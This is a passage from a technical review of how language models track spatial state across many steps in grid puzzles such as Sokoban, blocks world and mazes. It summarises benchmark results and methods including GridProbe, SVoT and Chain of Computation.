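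*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how low c can be for a written record. Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, processed 400 messages per run and began each reply with a running count of them. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count in one of the model's own replies by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false count and was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a program stated the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The instructions told the model to carry the count forward, which made the error harder to correct.

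In Serval, irrelevant text before each message made the count fail in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. Stating the correct count before every message prevented all of these failures, but a single reminder of the correct count after the first error was unreliable. Among the 14 runs with enough steps left to judge, the count stayed correct after the reminder in four, recovered but went wrong again in five, and never recovered in five.

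Training a model to repair its errors is not straightforward either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes attempts to do this by inserting mistakes into training examples, including 4×4 Sudoku boards.

### Does the error rate stay constant?

Sinha and colleagues tested how errors build up by having models keep a running sum. In each turn, the model received a five-letter word, looked up its value in a list and added that value to the total. Like a coordinate, each new total depends on the previous one. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs got longer.

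To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the whole history was correct, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Errors did not affect Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

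Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The setup also removed the thinking from earlier turns, so the models worked on each turn more independently and didn't refer back to previous answers in their reasoning. If the second reason is the main one, the result may not carry over to a maze that a model solves in one long chain of thought, where all its earlier mistakes remain in the text.

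On general benchmarks, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds attempts at self-correction in roughly 21–55% of thinking models' responses, compared with 3–15% for comparison models. These attempts may achieve little, since *FoE* (2026) reports that reflection corrects only a very small part of the errors in reasoning traces. Neither result comes from grid tasks.

The chance of a flawless run, pⁿ, depends only on the model's accuracy while its history is still correct, so self-conditioning on earlier mistakes does not change it. It affects how many more errors follow the first one and whether the model recovers. If we estimate p by averaging over whole runs, we include the less accurate moves after a first mistake, and pⁿ will be too low.

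Accuracy also varies from step to step. Pushkin and Abbé sampled 50 attempts at each step of Checkers Jumping and found almost no errors on most steps, but error rates above 50% on a few. The hard steps mostly differed between models. A majority vote among several attempts helps with random slips, but not when most attempts contain the same mistake. With 12 pieces of each colour, o4-mini never solved the puzzle when given only the current board at each step, and voting raised its success rate to only 16%.

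The paper's method, LEAD, reached 56%. When attempts at a step disagree, the model writes several moves ahead from both the current board and the previous one, and a vote across these overlapping sequences decides the move. Some context helped GPT-5.2, which got the hardest step of a larger puzzle right in half of its attempts when it started from the board just before that step, and in all of them when it started two moves earlier. Deleting the history keeps a model's old mistakes from affecting later moves, but it can also remove information the model needs to avoid or correct new ones.

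When some maps are harder than others, more runs are flawless than pⁿ predicts from average accuracy. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all maps and errs on 10% of moves on the other half. Its average accuracy per move is 95%, so pⁿ predicts that 36% of its 20-move runs will be flawless. The actual figure is 56%, because all the errors occur on the harder maps.

In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models for the complete contents of a grid of about 250 cells after up to 64 operations, such as moving objects, reflecting a region or growing a shape. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right in 95% of cases after one operation, 45% after 16 and 13% after 64. If every operation carried the same independent risk of error, its score after one operation would imply about 46% after 16 and 5% after 64. That estimate is close at 16 operations but too low at 64. For Claude 5 Sonnet,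 the same method fails much sooner. Its score of 71% after one operation would imply less than 1% after 16, but it scored 32%. Many of its early failures must have come from particular kinds of problem, or from answers that weren't valid grids, rather than from a risk that recurs with every operation.

A final grid that contains errors can still be mostly correct. After 64 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had 82% of their cells correct on average, whereas copying the starting grid would have given 51%. All six models were also more accurate on cells whose final value matched the initial one than on cells that had changed, which would be expected if copying is easier than updating. These scores are for final answers, so they don't measure how accurately the models redrew the grid along the way.

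### GridProbe: counting new errors separately

To measure e, one has to distinguish new errors from those that a model merely carries forward. GridProbe, which Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, introduced, does this for Sokoban. It has four probes and a solving task:

- Recognition: the model names the object in a marked cell.
- Localization: it gives the row and column of a marked cell.
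- Single-step prediction: it says what one move does, including whether a wall or a box blocks it.
- State tracking: it reports the player's position after each of 5, 10, 15 or 20 given moves.
- Solving: it plans moves that push every box onto a target.

Every board comes both as a text grid and as an image, with the same information and nearly identical prompts. These are the scores for four of the seven models. The tracking column gives the share of correct final positions, and the solving column counts only plans written in a single reply:

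| Model and input | Recognition | Localization | Single step | Tracking | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, text | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, image | 100.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-6.1, text | 98.3% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 86.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-6.1, image | 94.3% | 89.7% | 99.4% | 87.9% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, text | 75.8% | 83.3% | 81.0% | 60.4% | 8.9% |
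| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, image | 44.2% | 23.3% | 50.0% | 43.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, text | 27.5% | 81.2% | 28.7% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, image | 62.1% | 29.6% | 28.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The tracking scores pool all four route lengths, so GPT-6.1's 86.7% is not its accuracy after a particular number of moves. The boards in this probe had row and column labels to keep localization errors from affecting the results. GPT-6.1 and Gemini took the single-step and tracking probes only on 6×6 and 8×8 boards, while the Qwen models also had 10×10 boards, so the gaps between their scores are partly due to board size.

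A new error is a reported position that doesn't follow from the model's previous answer. In the 4×4 example, the missed wall is one new error, and the wrong positions after Up, Up and Right are inherited from it.

The published figures for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking allow a rough test of the simple model. With text boards, 83.7% of its 20-move sequences were still entirely correct after five moves, which implies an error rate of about 3.5% per move. This is close to the 3.6% new-error rate on the first move. If that rate stayed constant and no errors disappeared, the final position would be correct in about 65% of cases, averaged over the four sequence lengths. The actual figure was 60.4%, fairly close to this estimate.

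But the new-error rate over all moves was 11.0%, which would predict only 29%. Many of the additional errors were probably in sequences that had already gone wrong. Self-conditioning or a few difficult boards could cause this. The definition of a new error may also contribute. If a model jumps from a wrong position back to the correct one, the jump usually isn't a legal move from its previous answer, so the repair counts as a new error. The 11.0% therefore can't simply be substituted for e.

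With images, 56.5% of the 20-move sequences were entirely correct after five moves. At a constant error rate, about 29% of final positions would then be correct, but the model got 43.1% right. Either it recovered from some errors, or it became more accurate on the later moves of sequences that were still correct after the early moves.

Obstacles caused a large share of the errors. Working from text, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking made new errors on 7.3% of moves into a wall and 22.6% of moves into a box with a wall behind it. GPT-6.1 stayed below 5% when the player walked freely, pushed a box or hit a wall, but erred on 15.0% of moves into a box with a wall behind it. Its average accuracy on a route therefore depends heavily on how many of these blocked pushes the route contains.

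The other four open-weight models failed before errors could build up. From text, they predicted the result of a single move correctly in only 20–30% of cases, where random guessing would score 20%. Walls or boxes block 60% of the moves in this probe, but the three models that answer without reasoning predicted a blocked move at most 10.3% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the board with a statement of what was in the two cells ahead of the player, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's score rose from 28.7% to 98.3%, which shows that it could apply the rule but couldn't find the relevant cells on the map.

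Zhang and colleagues also trained the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to read boards, leaving its language model unchanged. The rate of new errors on the first move from an image fell from 11.2% to 1.1%, and the share of correct final positions rose from 43.1% to 67.9%. The new-error rate over all moves fell much less, from 16.9% to 12.8%. Better reading mainly gave the model a correct starting point, and most errors in later updates remained.

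### Returning a correct board every few moves

If a model's own record becomes unreliable, a program can replace it with a correct one. In GridProbe's interactive version of Sokoban, the model gives up to three moves at a time, a program carries them out, and the model receives the new board. These are the solving rates from text, including versions with up to five or seven moves per turn:

| Model | Whole plan in one reply | Up to 3 moves | Up to 5 moves | Up to 7 moves |
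|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 66.2% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 84.0% | 88.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 8.9% | 32.4% | 28.0% | 25.8% |

GPT-6.1 gained 19 points from seeing a new board after at most three moves, while Gemini gained only 4. Zhang and colleagues link this difference, which also appears with images, to GPT-6.1's less accurate tracking. This is plausible, but the interactive version differs in other ways too. The model can replace its plan with a better one when it sees the new board, and it gets a new round of reasoning each turn. It can also recover from an invalid answer, which ends the attempt in the single-reply version but only uses up a turn in the interactive one.

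GPT-6.1's failures suggest that these opportunities mattered. When it had to give its whole plan in a single reply, it failed on 76 of the 225 text levels. In 22 of these, it pushed a box into a position that made the level unsolvable. In the other 54, its plan ran out of moves, never pushed a box or was invalid. When it received an updated board after at most three moves, only two failures came from running out of moves or turns, while unsolvable positions rose to 31. The gain therefore came from attempts that would otherwise have ended unfinished or without a usable plan. Some of those plans may have failed because GPT-6.1 lost track of the board, but a second chance to plan would help with them too.

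If correct boards helped mainly by preventing tracking errors, success rates should fall as the model makes more moves between boards. They don't for GPT-6.1 or Gemini. The rate for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which tracks less accurately, falls from 32.4% to 25.8%, but a difference of that size in 225 levels could be due to chance. An experiment could better separate the effects of tracking and replanning by testing two conditions. In one, the model would receive a correct board but have to continue its original plan. In the other, it could replan but would have only a list of its past moves.

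### Letting a tool keep the map

A tool can also store the map, so the model never has to copy it. *GraphWalk* (Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman, 2026) puts 10×10 mazes into a graph database, with one node for each cell and links between neighbouring cells. When the model queries a cell, the tool marks it as visited and returns the open cells next to it. A second tool connects the visited cells into a path. The model still has to decide where to go and when to turn back.

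On ten mazes whose shortest route had at least 15 steps, GPT-4.1 solved one with the full maze in its prompt and all ten with the tools. GPT-4.1-mini went from none to ten, GPT-4o-mini from none to eight and GPT-4o from one to six. Marking visited cells probably removes a common source of error. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examines models that write out searches. In about two thirds of first errors, the model applied a step correctly but confused new states with ones it had already visited. The models almost never chose the wrong state to explore next.

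GraphWalk doesn't isolate the benefit of a correct record, however. The database also gives the straight-line distance from each cell to the goal, which the models without tools didn't receive, and Ghandi and colleagues say this hint was important for choosing directions. The tools also split the task into about 15 to 27 separate decisions and put the final path together. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, solved all ten mazes without the tools, while GPT-4.1-nano solved none with or without them.

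## Recording several moving objects in Sokoban and blocks world

A push in Sokoban changes both the player's cell and the box's, and moving a block in blocks world also changes which other blocks are free to move. The record therefore has to show what moved and what stayed put. It also has to reflect whether the rules allowed the move, because a blocked push changes nothing. Even strong models get this wrong, as GPT-6.1 did on blocked pushes in GridProbe.

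The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is planning researchers' standard notation for describing how actions change a state. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it, and *effects*, which hold after it. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the final state satisfies the goal. Anything not listed in an action's effects stays the same, so a PDDL author doesn't have to list the objects that didn't move. A model that rewrites the whole state has to copy the unchanged parts correctly.

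### One push and one block

Take the 4×4 grid from the first section, with its wall at (2,1), and add boxes at (1,2) and (3,2). The player is at (1,3) and moves Left:

```
before    after     precondition   (1,2) holds a box, and the cell
....      ....                     beyond it, (1,1), is free
..BP      .BP.      effect         player (1,3) -> (1,2)
.#..      .#..                     box    (1,2) -> (1,1)
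..B.      ..B.      unchanged      box at (3,2), wall at (2,1)
```

The first Left pushes the box and changes three cells of the drawing, while an ordinary step changes two. A second Left pushes the box to (1,0), and a third does nothing because the box is at the edge. Left therefore has three possible effects, and the model has to look two cells ahead to know which applies.

If the model records the first push as an ordinary step and doesn't move the box, the `P` replaces the `B` on a character grid and the box disappears. In a coordinate log, the player and the box end up with the same coordinates, so the mistake is visible.

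In blocks world, let C stand on A, with B beside them on the table. The brackets list each stack from the bottom up:

```
before         [A, C]  [B]
move           C onto B
precondition   nothing stands on C, and nothing stands on B
effect         C stands on B and no longer on A
               A is now free to move, and B no longer is
unchanged      A and B stand on the table
after          [A]  [B, C]
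```

Putting C on B doesn't move B, but it makes picking B up illegal. If the log recorded only "C is on B", the model would have to work that out later.

### Worked examples in blocks world

One approach is to show a model an example written out like this, in the hope that it copies the method. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tried this with GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In one of their prompts, the example gives the state before each action, the reason the action is allowed and the state after it. They tested this prompt on 261 easy problems, in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single given stack. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the stated order.

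| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Examples without annotations | 13.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| Examples with states and reasons | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Examples of unstacking everything, then rebuilding | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Examples of building one stack from the table | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

Adding the states and reasons hardly helped GPT-4, which solved 18 problems with them and 16 without, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 43 to 12. The prompt in the fourth row uses the same example problems but explains a procedure for choosing moves, and it did far better. In planning terms, the annotations taught a world model, meaning how moves change the state, but the language models mainly lacked a policy, meaning a way to choose moves.

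Stechly and colleagues stress that only the narrowest prompt, in the last row, came close to preserving the gain. This claim seems too strong, since the general procedure got 51.3% with GPT-4 and beat the narrow one with Claude 3 Opus. The evidence is stronger for their finding that, with every prompt they used, accuracy dropped quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples.

They also doubt that accumulating errors explain such failures. In a separate test on nested arithmetic, the models got all 118 possible single operations right but still didn't generalize from worked examples to long expressions. This shows that the models knew the operations, but they could still have made mistakes that arise only when an operation appears in a long text, such as picking up the wrong number. Asking models to check preconditions has nevertheless remained common practice, and *What We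 Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) includes it in the example reasoning it gives to models.

### The collapse with size, and the objection to it

Reasoning models did better until the puzzles grew too large. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles of gradually increasing size. These included blocks world and Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Near that size, the models also began to reason less, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Including the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help on either of the two puzzles where Shojaee and colleagues tried it.

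*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the tests confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out an answer. It claims that some answers were too long for the models to output, that the scoring overlooked puzzles with no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

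The objection about answer length holds for large Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, and a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move. But the models began to fail at eight disks, which take only 255 moves. Long answers and impossible puzzles can't explain the failures in blocks world, because any arrangement can be turned into any other in at most two moves per block. However, the puzzle requires the fewest moves, so the models may have lost track of the stacks or chosen their moves badly. The results are therefore only weak evidence about why these models failed on larger puzzles.

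### SokoBench and newer models

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses Sokoban levels that leave the player almost no choice of moves. Each level is a corridor one cell wide and 5 to 100 cells long, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The solution is one direction repeated the right number of times. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B did well in short corridors, did worse once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and failed almost completely in the longest corridors.

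Monti and colleagues present this as a limit on planning, but they trace most of the errors to miscounting the corridor. A second experiment supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini described each corridor in PDDL, and an ordinary planning program worked out the moves. The program never makes an illegal move, yet accuracy improved only modestly. In 320 runs, the model wrote a description with invalid syntax just seven times. In most of the other failures, its description was valid but didn't match the corridor, so the program solved a different puzzle.

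None of these scores reflects what current models can do. Monti and colleagues cite success rates of 10–12% on Sokoban for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved four in five of the levels in GridProbe. Those levels are different, so the numbers don't measure the improvement exactly, but Gemini 3.8 Flash presumably wouldn't fail on one box in a corridor.

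### SVoT: a check, a state and an image for every move

In *SVoT* (State-aware Visualization-of-Thought), Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Anole-7B to write out preconditions and effects at each move. Anole-7B is a small open model that can produce text and images in one sequence. The task is pure state tracking. The model receives a picture of the board, the starting positions and a list of moves, and has to report where everything ends up.

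Here is one push in slightly simplified form, based on an example from the paper:

```
so far     player (1,3)   boxes (2,1), (1,2)   picture of the board
move       Left
check      a box is on the left, and the cell beyond it is free
state      Left   player (1,2)   boxes (2,1), (1,1)
check      the same reasoning, now for the picture
picture    the new board
```

If zᵢ is the written state after move i, vᵢ the picture, and cᵢ and cᵢ′ the two checks, the model generates

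```
cᵢ , zᵢ   ~  p_θ( · | task, z₁…zᵢ₋₁, v₁…vᵢ₋₁ )
cᵢ′, vᵢ   ~  p_θ( · | task, z₁…zᵢ,   v₁…vᵢ₋₁ )
```

The checks appear only on the left. To save space, the model drops each check after using it, but it keeps every earlier state and picture.

The model first learned to imitate correct checks, states and pictures, and was then trained by reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each. The state reward was the share of written fields that exactly matched the correct values. If the fields were the move, the player's position and the box positions, a model that failed to update the box positions would score two out of three. The check reward was the share of key phrases the model got right, such as whether there was a box ahead. The image reward compared the picture with the correct one cell by cell, gave ten times more weight to cells with objects, and penalized blur. The model made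 four attempts at each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

During training, a program tests whether each of the model's checks is correct. When the trained model solves a new puzzle, it checks its own moves, and nothing else catches a false check.

### Which parts of SVoT helped

On 4×4 boards, the training examples had three to seven moves and one or two boxes. The harder, out-of-distribution tests had eight to ten moves, always two boxes, and more walls. On larger boards, they had three boxes. These are the shares of harder Sokoban cases in which the model gave the player's and all the boxes' final positions correctly:

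| Version | 4×4 | 5×5 | 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVoT | 68.3% | 53.3% | 48.3% |
| Without images | 43.3% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 21.7% | 16.7% |
| Without reinforcement learning or checks | 26.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Multimodal VoT | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The bottom two rows are the clearest evidence for keeping a written state. Multimodal VoT draws a picture after every move but writes down only the move. Adding the coordinates of the player and boxes raised the 4×4 score from 3.3% to 26.7%, without checks or reinforcement learning.

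Without reinforcement learning, the written checks did little. On 4×4 boards, the model scored 25.0% with checks and 26.7% without them, a gap of one or two cases. The checks added five points on 5×5 boards and nothing on 6×6 boards. This resembles what Stechly and colleagues found with prompts: a model can learn to write "the cell beyond it is free" without learning to check whether the cell is free.

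The large improvement came from rewarding both the checks and the states and pictures. Lei and colleagues also trained a version that wrote checks but received rewards only for its states and pictures. It scored 45.0% on 5×5 boards and 33.3% on 6×6 boards. Rewarding the states and pictures therefore added 23 points on 5×5 boards and about 17 on 6×6 boards. Rewarding the checks as well added another 8 points on 5×5 boards and about 15 on 6×6 boards. No version used reinforcement learning without written checks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the checks are necessary.

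Removing the images lowered the score by 25 points on 4×4 boards. One likely reason is that the written state lists the player and the boxes but not the walls, so only the pictures show the walls in the running record. Adding the walls to the text might recover some of the loss, but the experiment did not test this. Leaving out a picture presumably also removes the check that comes before it.

Scores also depend on the answer format. On the same 4×4 tests, multimodal VoT scored 61.7% when it chose the final state from four options, but 3.3% when it described the state in its own words. Multiple-choice scores can therefore hide an almost complete failure to track the boxes.

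SVoT improves on a weak starting point, and 68.3% is not high by current standards. GPT-4o, which had no special training, scored 36.7% on the same 4×4 cases by reasoning in text. The paper does not compare SVoT with a recent frontier model.

### The failure on counting balls

Lei and colleagues also designed a game called Gather, in which one move can cross several cells, as in "move down 4 steps". The player collects every coloured ball along the way, and the model has to report its final position and how many balls of each colour it collected. On the harder tests, SVoT got 16.7% right on 4×4 boards and 1.7% on each of the two larger sizes.

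To find the cause, they gave the model a correct record and asked for one more move. On the harder 4×4 cases, its written state had the right position 91% of the time and the right ball count 51%. On 6×6 boards, the figures were 89% and 41%. The model usually recorded where the player landed but often failed to account for the balls passed on the way.

SVoT scored 57–67% on the harder tests of Pacman, a simpler game in which each move covers one cell and collects at most one coin, so counting alone doesn't seem to be the problem. A long move in Gather combines several transitions, and the model writes a single check for all of them. Splitting "down 4" into four recorded steps would be an obvious remedy, but it might not be enough because colours also make Gather harder.

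The errors probably cluster on certain boards. The harder 4×4 cases average about ten moves. If each count had an independent 51% chance of being right, all ten would be right in about one case in a thousand, but the model's score was one in six.

### Chain of Computation: reading only the current state

Futuhi and Sturtevant took nearly the opposite approach with Chain of Computation, a system in which the model writes no explicit checks and is not given its own history. A program keeps a memory divided into numbered blocks. At each step, the model reads one block, which contains everything it needs, and writes an action, a new block and the number of the block to read next. The process stops when that number is −1.

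In blocks world, the procedure is the one from Stechly and colleagues' more general prompt: put every block on the table, then build the goal. One step looks like this, slightly shortened:

```
reads     unstacking   now [B1, B6, B2]   goal [B5, B3, B6, B1, B4, B2]
writes    Move B2
          unstacking   now [B1, B6]       goal [B5, B3, B6, B1, B4, B2]
          next: the block just written
```

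Futuhi and Sturtevant trained the model, which has only about 25 million parameters, from scratch on pairs of this kind, using 500 random problems for each number of blocks from 5 to 40. It solved all 50 new test problems at each size, and all 40,320 possible starting stacks of eight blocks. When the blocks started in several stacks, it solved 99.89% of the problems. With only 30 training problems per size, it solved 92% of the 40-block problems with a single starting stack, but with five it solved none.

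The procedure makes the record easy to keep. The next block to remove is always the last one in a list, so the model never has to check whether a move is legal, and each step adds or deletes one item. The plans aren't the shortest possible, because they use two moves per block even if most of the blocks are already in place.

The model also fails when a problem includes a block number it never saw in training or is larger than the problems it trained on.

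### Tower of Hanoi without a state

For Tower of Hanoi, the memory holds instructions instead of positions. To move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3, the model writes three smaller instructions: move two disks to peg 2, move disk 3 to peg 3, and move the two disks onto disk 3. It splits these further until each instruction is a single move.

Futuhi and Sturtevant held back some of the instructions from training to see whether the model could work them out. It solved an average of 92% of the puzzles with 1 to 15 disks when 5% of the instructions were held back, and 41% when 50% were. Most failures occurred because the model miscalculated the number of the block to read next. When a program did this calculation, the model solved every puzzle. With 15% of the instructions held back, it also solved every puzzle up to 20 disks when the memory was a simple stack, where the model always reads the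 top item and needs no block numbers.

A 20-disk solution has 1,048,575 moves, but there are at most 240 different instructions for 20 disks, because each instruction names two pegs and either a disk or a number of disks. The model had seen 85% of these instructions in the dataset. The result shows that a small model can apply a short list of rules a million times without accumulating errors.

It provides little evidence about spatial records, because the model never writes down where the disks are. In one 15-disk run, the model carried out an entire plan without an illegal move but left the three largest disks on the first peg, and nothing in its memory could have revealed the mistake.

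### A maze search made of redrawn grids

The maze experiment does keep a full state, and in the most repetitive format possible. The model searches depth-first, which means that it follows one path until it reaches a dead end and then returns to the last unexplored branch. At each step, it reads one complete drawing of the maze and writes a new complete drawing for every cell it could enter next. Here `@` is a wall, `X` the current cell, `O` the path so far and `G` the goal:

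```
reads      writes: down     writes: right
@@@@@      @@@@@            @@@@@
@X..@      @O..@            @OX.@
@.@.@      @X@.@            @.@.@
@.@G@      @.@G@            @.@G@
@@@@@      @@@@@            @@@@@
```

A program keeps the drawings in a stack and returns the top one to the model. In this maze, the model first tries the way down. When it hits the dead end, it writes nothing, and the program returns the drawing on the right, unchanged, so the model doesn't have to retrace its steps. This is an advantage of complete drawings over a log of changes, and it would matter even more in Sokoban, where some pushes can't be undone.

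Futuhi and Sturtevant tested the model on 45 new mazes with no loops, with ten searches in each:

| Maze size | Drawings per search | Searches completed |
|---|---|---|
| 11×11 | 26 | 150 of 150 |
| 21×21 | 107 | 150 of 150 |
| 31×31 | 242 | 149 of 150 |

A 31×31 drawing has 961 cells, so the average search at that size involved about 233,000 symbols. The 150 searches involved roughly 35 million symbols in total, and one search failed. Some harmless copying errors may have gone unnoticed, but a transformer can clearly copy a grid.

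However, this model had help that ordinary language models lack. The system labelled every symbol with its row and column, so the model didn't have to count symbols to find the cell below. It also marked the current cell and its four neighbours as editable and the rest of the maze as text to copy. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these labels from the effect of reading one drawing at a time.

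The comparison with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model 778 times larger, suggests that a short context alone isn't enough. The larger model completed no searches, whether it read one drawing at a time (with or without an example) or kept the whole history in its context. It usually went wrong on the first step, before any history had accumulated. But it had only instructions, while the small model had trained on exactly this task. A fairer test, which the paper doesn't include, would train the small model with its full history.

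The search also fails on open maps, where paths can rejoin. It keeps no list of the cells it has visited on other branches, so it may explore the same places again. The training mazes never had loops, and the model hadn't learned to handle them.

### What the theorem assumes

Futuhi and Sturtevant support their design with a theorem about accumulated text. It uses the previous section's recovery formula, but the result is now a minimum because c is only an upper limit on the chance of recovery. The new-error rate, ε, stays constant if the model reads only the current block. If old text accumulates, then according to the theorem ε rises until the model is guessing at random from its whole vocabulary.

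The reason is that a transformer divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens in its context. In the simplest case, with one correct token and one rival, the error rate after t steps is

```
εₜ  =  Φ( Φ⁻¹(ε) / √(1 + ρt / (r·e^(2Δ))) )
```

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r is the number of relevant tokens, and ρ is the number of irrelevant tokens each step adds. Δ measures how strongly the model favours relevant tokens over irrelevant ones. If ε is 1% and each step adds as many irrelevant tokens as there are relevant ones, then with Δ = 2 the error rate reaches 8% after 100 steps and 30% after 1,000. With Δ = 5, it is 1.1% after 1,000 steps. The theorem holds for any fixed Δ if the text grows forever, but at realistic lengths the error rate depends almost entirely on how well the model has learned to ignore old text.

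The proof also assumes a transformer with a single attention layer, and treats old text as random noise that neither supports nor opposes the right answer. But old drawings of a grid look almost the same as the current one, so they could mislead a model more than noise would, or help it notice that a wall has disappeared. The theorem also leaves out the benefit of earlier context, some of which helped GPT-5.2 in Checkers Jumping. Accumulated text didn't stop Claude Sonnet 5.5 from tracking long lists of swaps.

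Finally, both results are lower bounds on failure. A lower minimum for the short context doesn't prove that it fails less often.

### Checking each update or limiting what the next step reads

A check can stop a bad update before it enters the record, such as one that pushes a box into a wall. A short context doesn't prevent bad updates of that kind, but it keeps the model from reading an outdated position or continuing a pattern of earlier errors.

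Neither SVoT nor Chain of Computation is designed to repair a state that is already wrong. SVoT keeps its earlier states, so it could in principle use them to find the error, but its training prompts always contained correct states, so it was never trained to do this. Chain of Computation discards its earlier states, so if a block goes missing from the list, later steps have no record of it. It therefore needs an extremely low rate of new errors, which its training achieved on familiar problems.

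Both also depend on a correct start, just as the planning program in SokoBench depended on GPT-5-mini's description of the corridor.

We can't tell from the scores which method is better, because the tasks differ. SVoT tracks moves it is given, including impossible ones, on boards where a move can shift two objects. Chain of Computation chooses its own moves by a fixed procedure, and only one thing moves at a time in its block and maze tasks. Its scores near 100% therefore don't show that it would work on Sokoban.

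The two ideas are compatible, though. In Sokoban, SVoT's latest state and picture show the player, the boxes and the walls, which are all the next move depends on. One could delete the earlier states and pictures, keep the checks and rerun the same tests. A higher score would mean the old states had been hurting performance, while a lower score would mean the model had been using them.

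## Drawing images instead of character grids

SVoT's scores fell when Lei and colleagues removed its pictures, probably because only the pictures kept track of the walls. An image can show such details without the model having to list them. A model can draw while reasoning by writing code for a drawing program, or by generating the image itself if it was trained to produce images. Instead of a visible picture, some models compute a few vectors meant to serve the same purpose.

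### Drawing with code

Many models can read images but not produce them. In *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, Menon, Zemel and Vondrick (2024) had GPT-4o draw by writing Python code instead, using Matplotlib or Turtle, two drawing libraries. They prompted it not to answer until it had considered the image. A Python interpreter ran the code, and GPT-4o received the resulting image along with the question.

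Menon and colleagues used the navigation tasks of Yamada and colleagues, which include layouts other than square grids. The places may lie on a ring, at the corners of hexagonal or triangular tiles, or on a rhombus, which is a square grid turned by 45 degrees. In one example with a single hexagonal tile, the player finds an ice pop at the top corner, then moves down-right, down, down-left, up-left, up and up-right. This path goes around the tile and returns to the top corner, so the answer is the ice pop.

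Yamada and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers without explanation. On eight-step paths, it got 71% right on square grids and 66% on the rhombus, but on hexagons it scored below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Across 6,100 answers, the odds of being right on a hexagonal layout were about a tenth of those on a square grid with the same number of steps. Each further step cut the odds by 29%, while the number of connections in the layout had no measurable effect.

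GPT-4o scored as follows when it answered directly, reasoned in text or drew a picture with code:

| Method | Ring | Hexagon | Triangle | Square | Rhombus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 14% | 3% | 16% | 68% | 63% |
| Chain of thought | 25% | 8% | 26% | 98% | 51% |
| Drawing with code | 41% | 61% | 55% | 50% | 52% |

Drawing helped on the ring, hexagons and triangles, but roughly halved the score on square grids. Menon and colleagues suggest, following Yamada and colleagues, that square grids are easy to write as coordinates and are common in training data. Hexagons can have whole-number coordinates too, but the model has to find a suitable system, such as this one in (row, column) form:

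```
down-right (+1,+1)    down (+2, 0)    down-left (+1,-1)
up-left    (-1,-1)    up   (-2, 0)    up-right  (-1,+1)
```

The six moves add up to (0,0), so a log in these units would show that the path closes. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4o could use such a system if the prompt supplied it.

Coordinates can't be the whole explanation, because a position on a ring is a single number and chain of thought still got only 25% right on the ring. The rhombus is the same grid as the square with different names for the moves, yet chain of thought raised the score on the square by 30 points and lowered it on the rhombus by 12. Unfamiliar wording or layouts may matter as much as the geometry.

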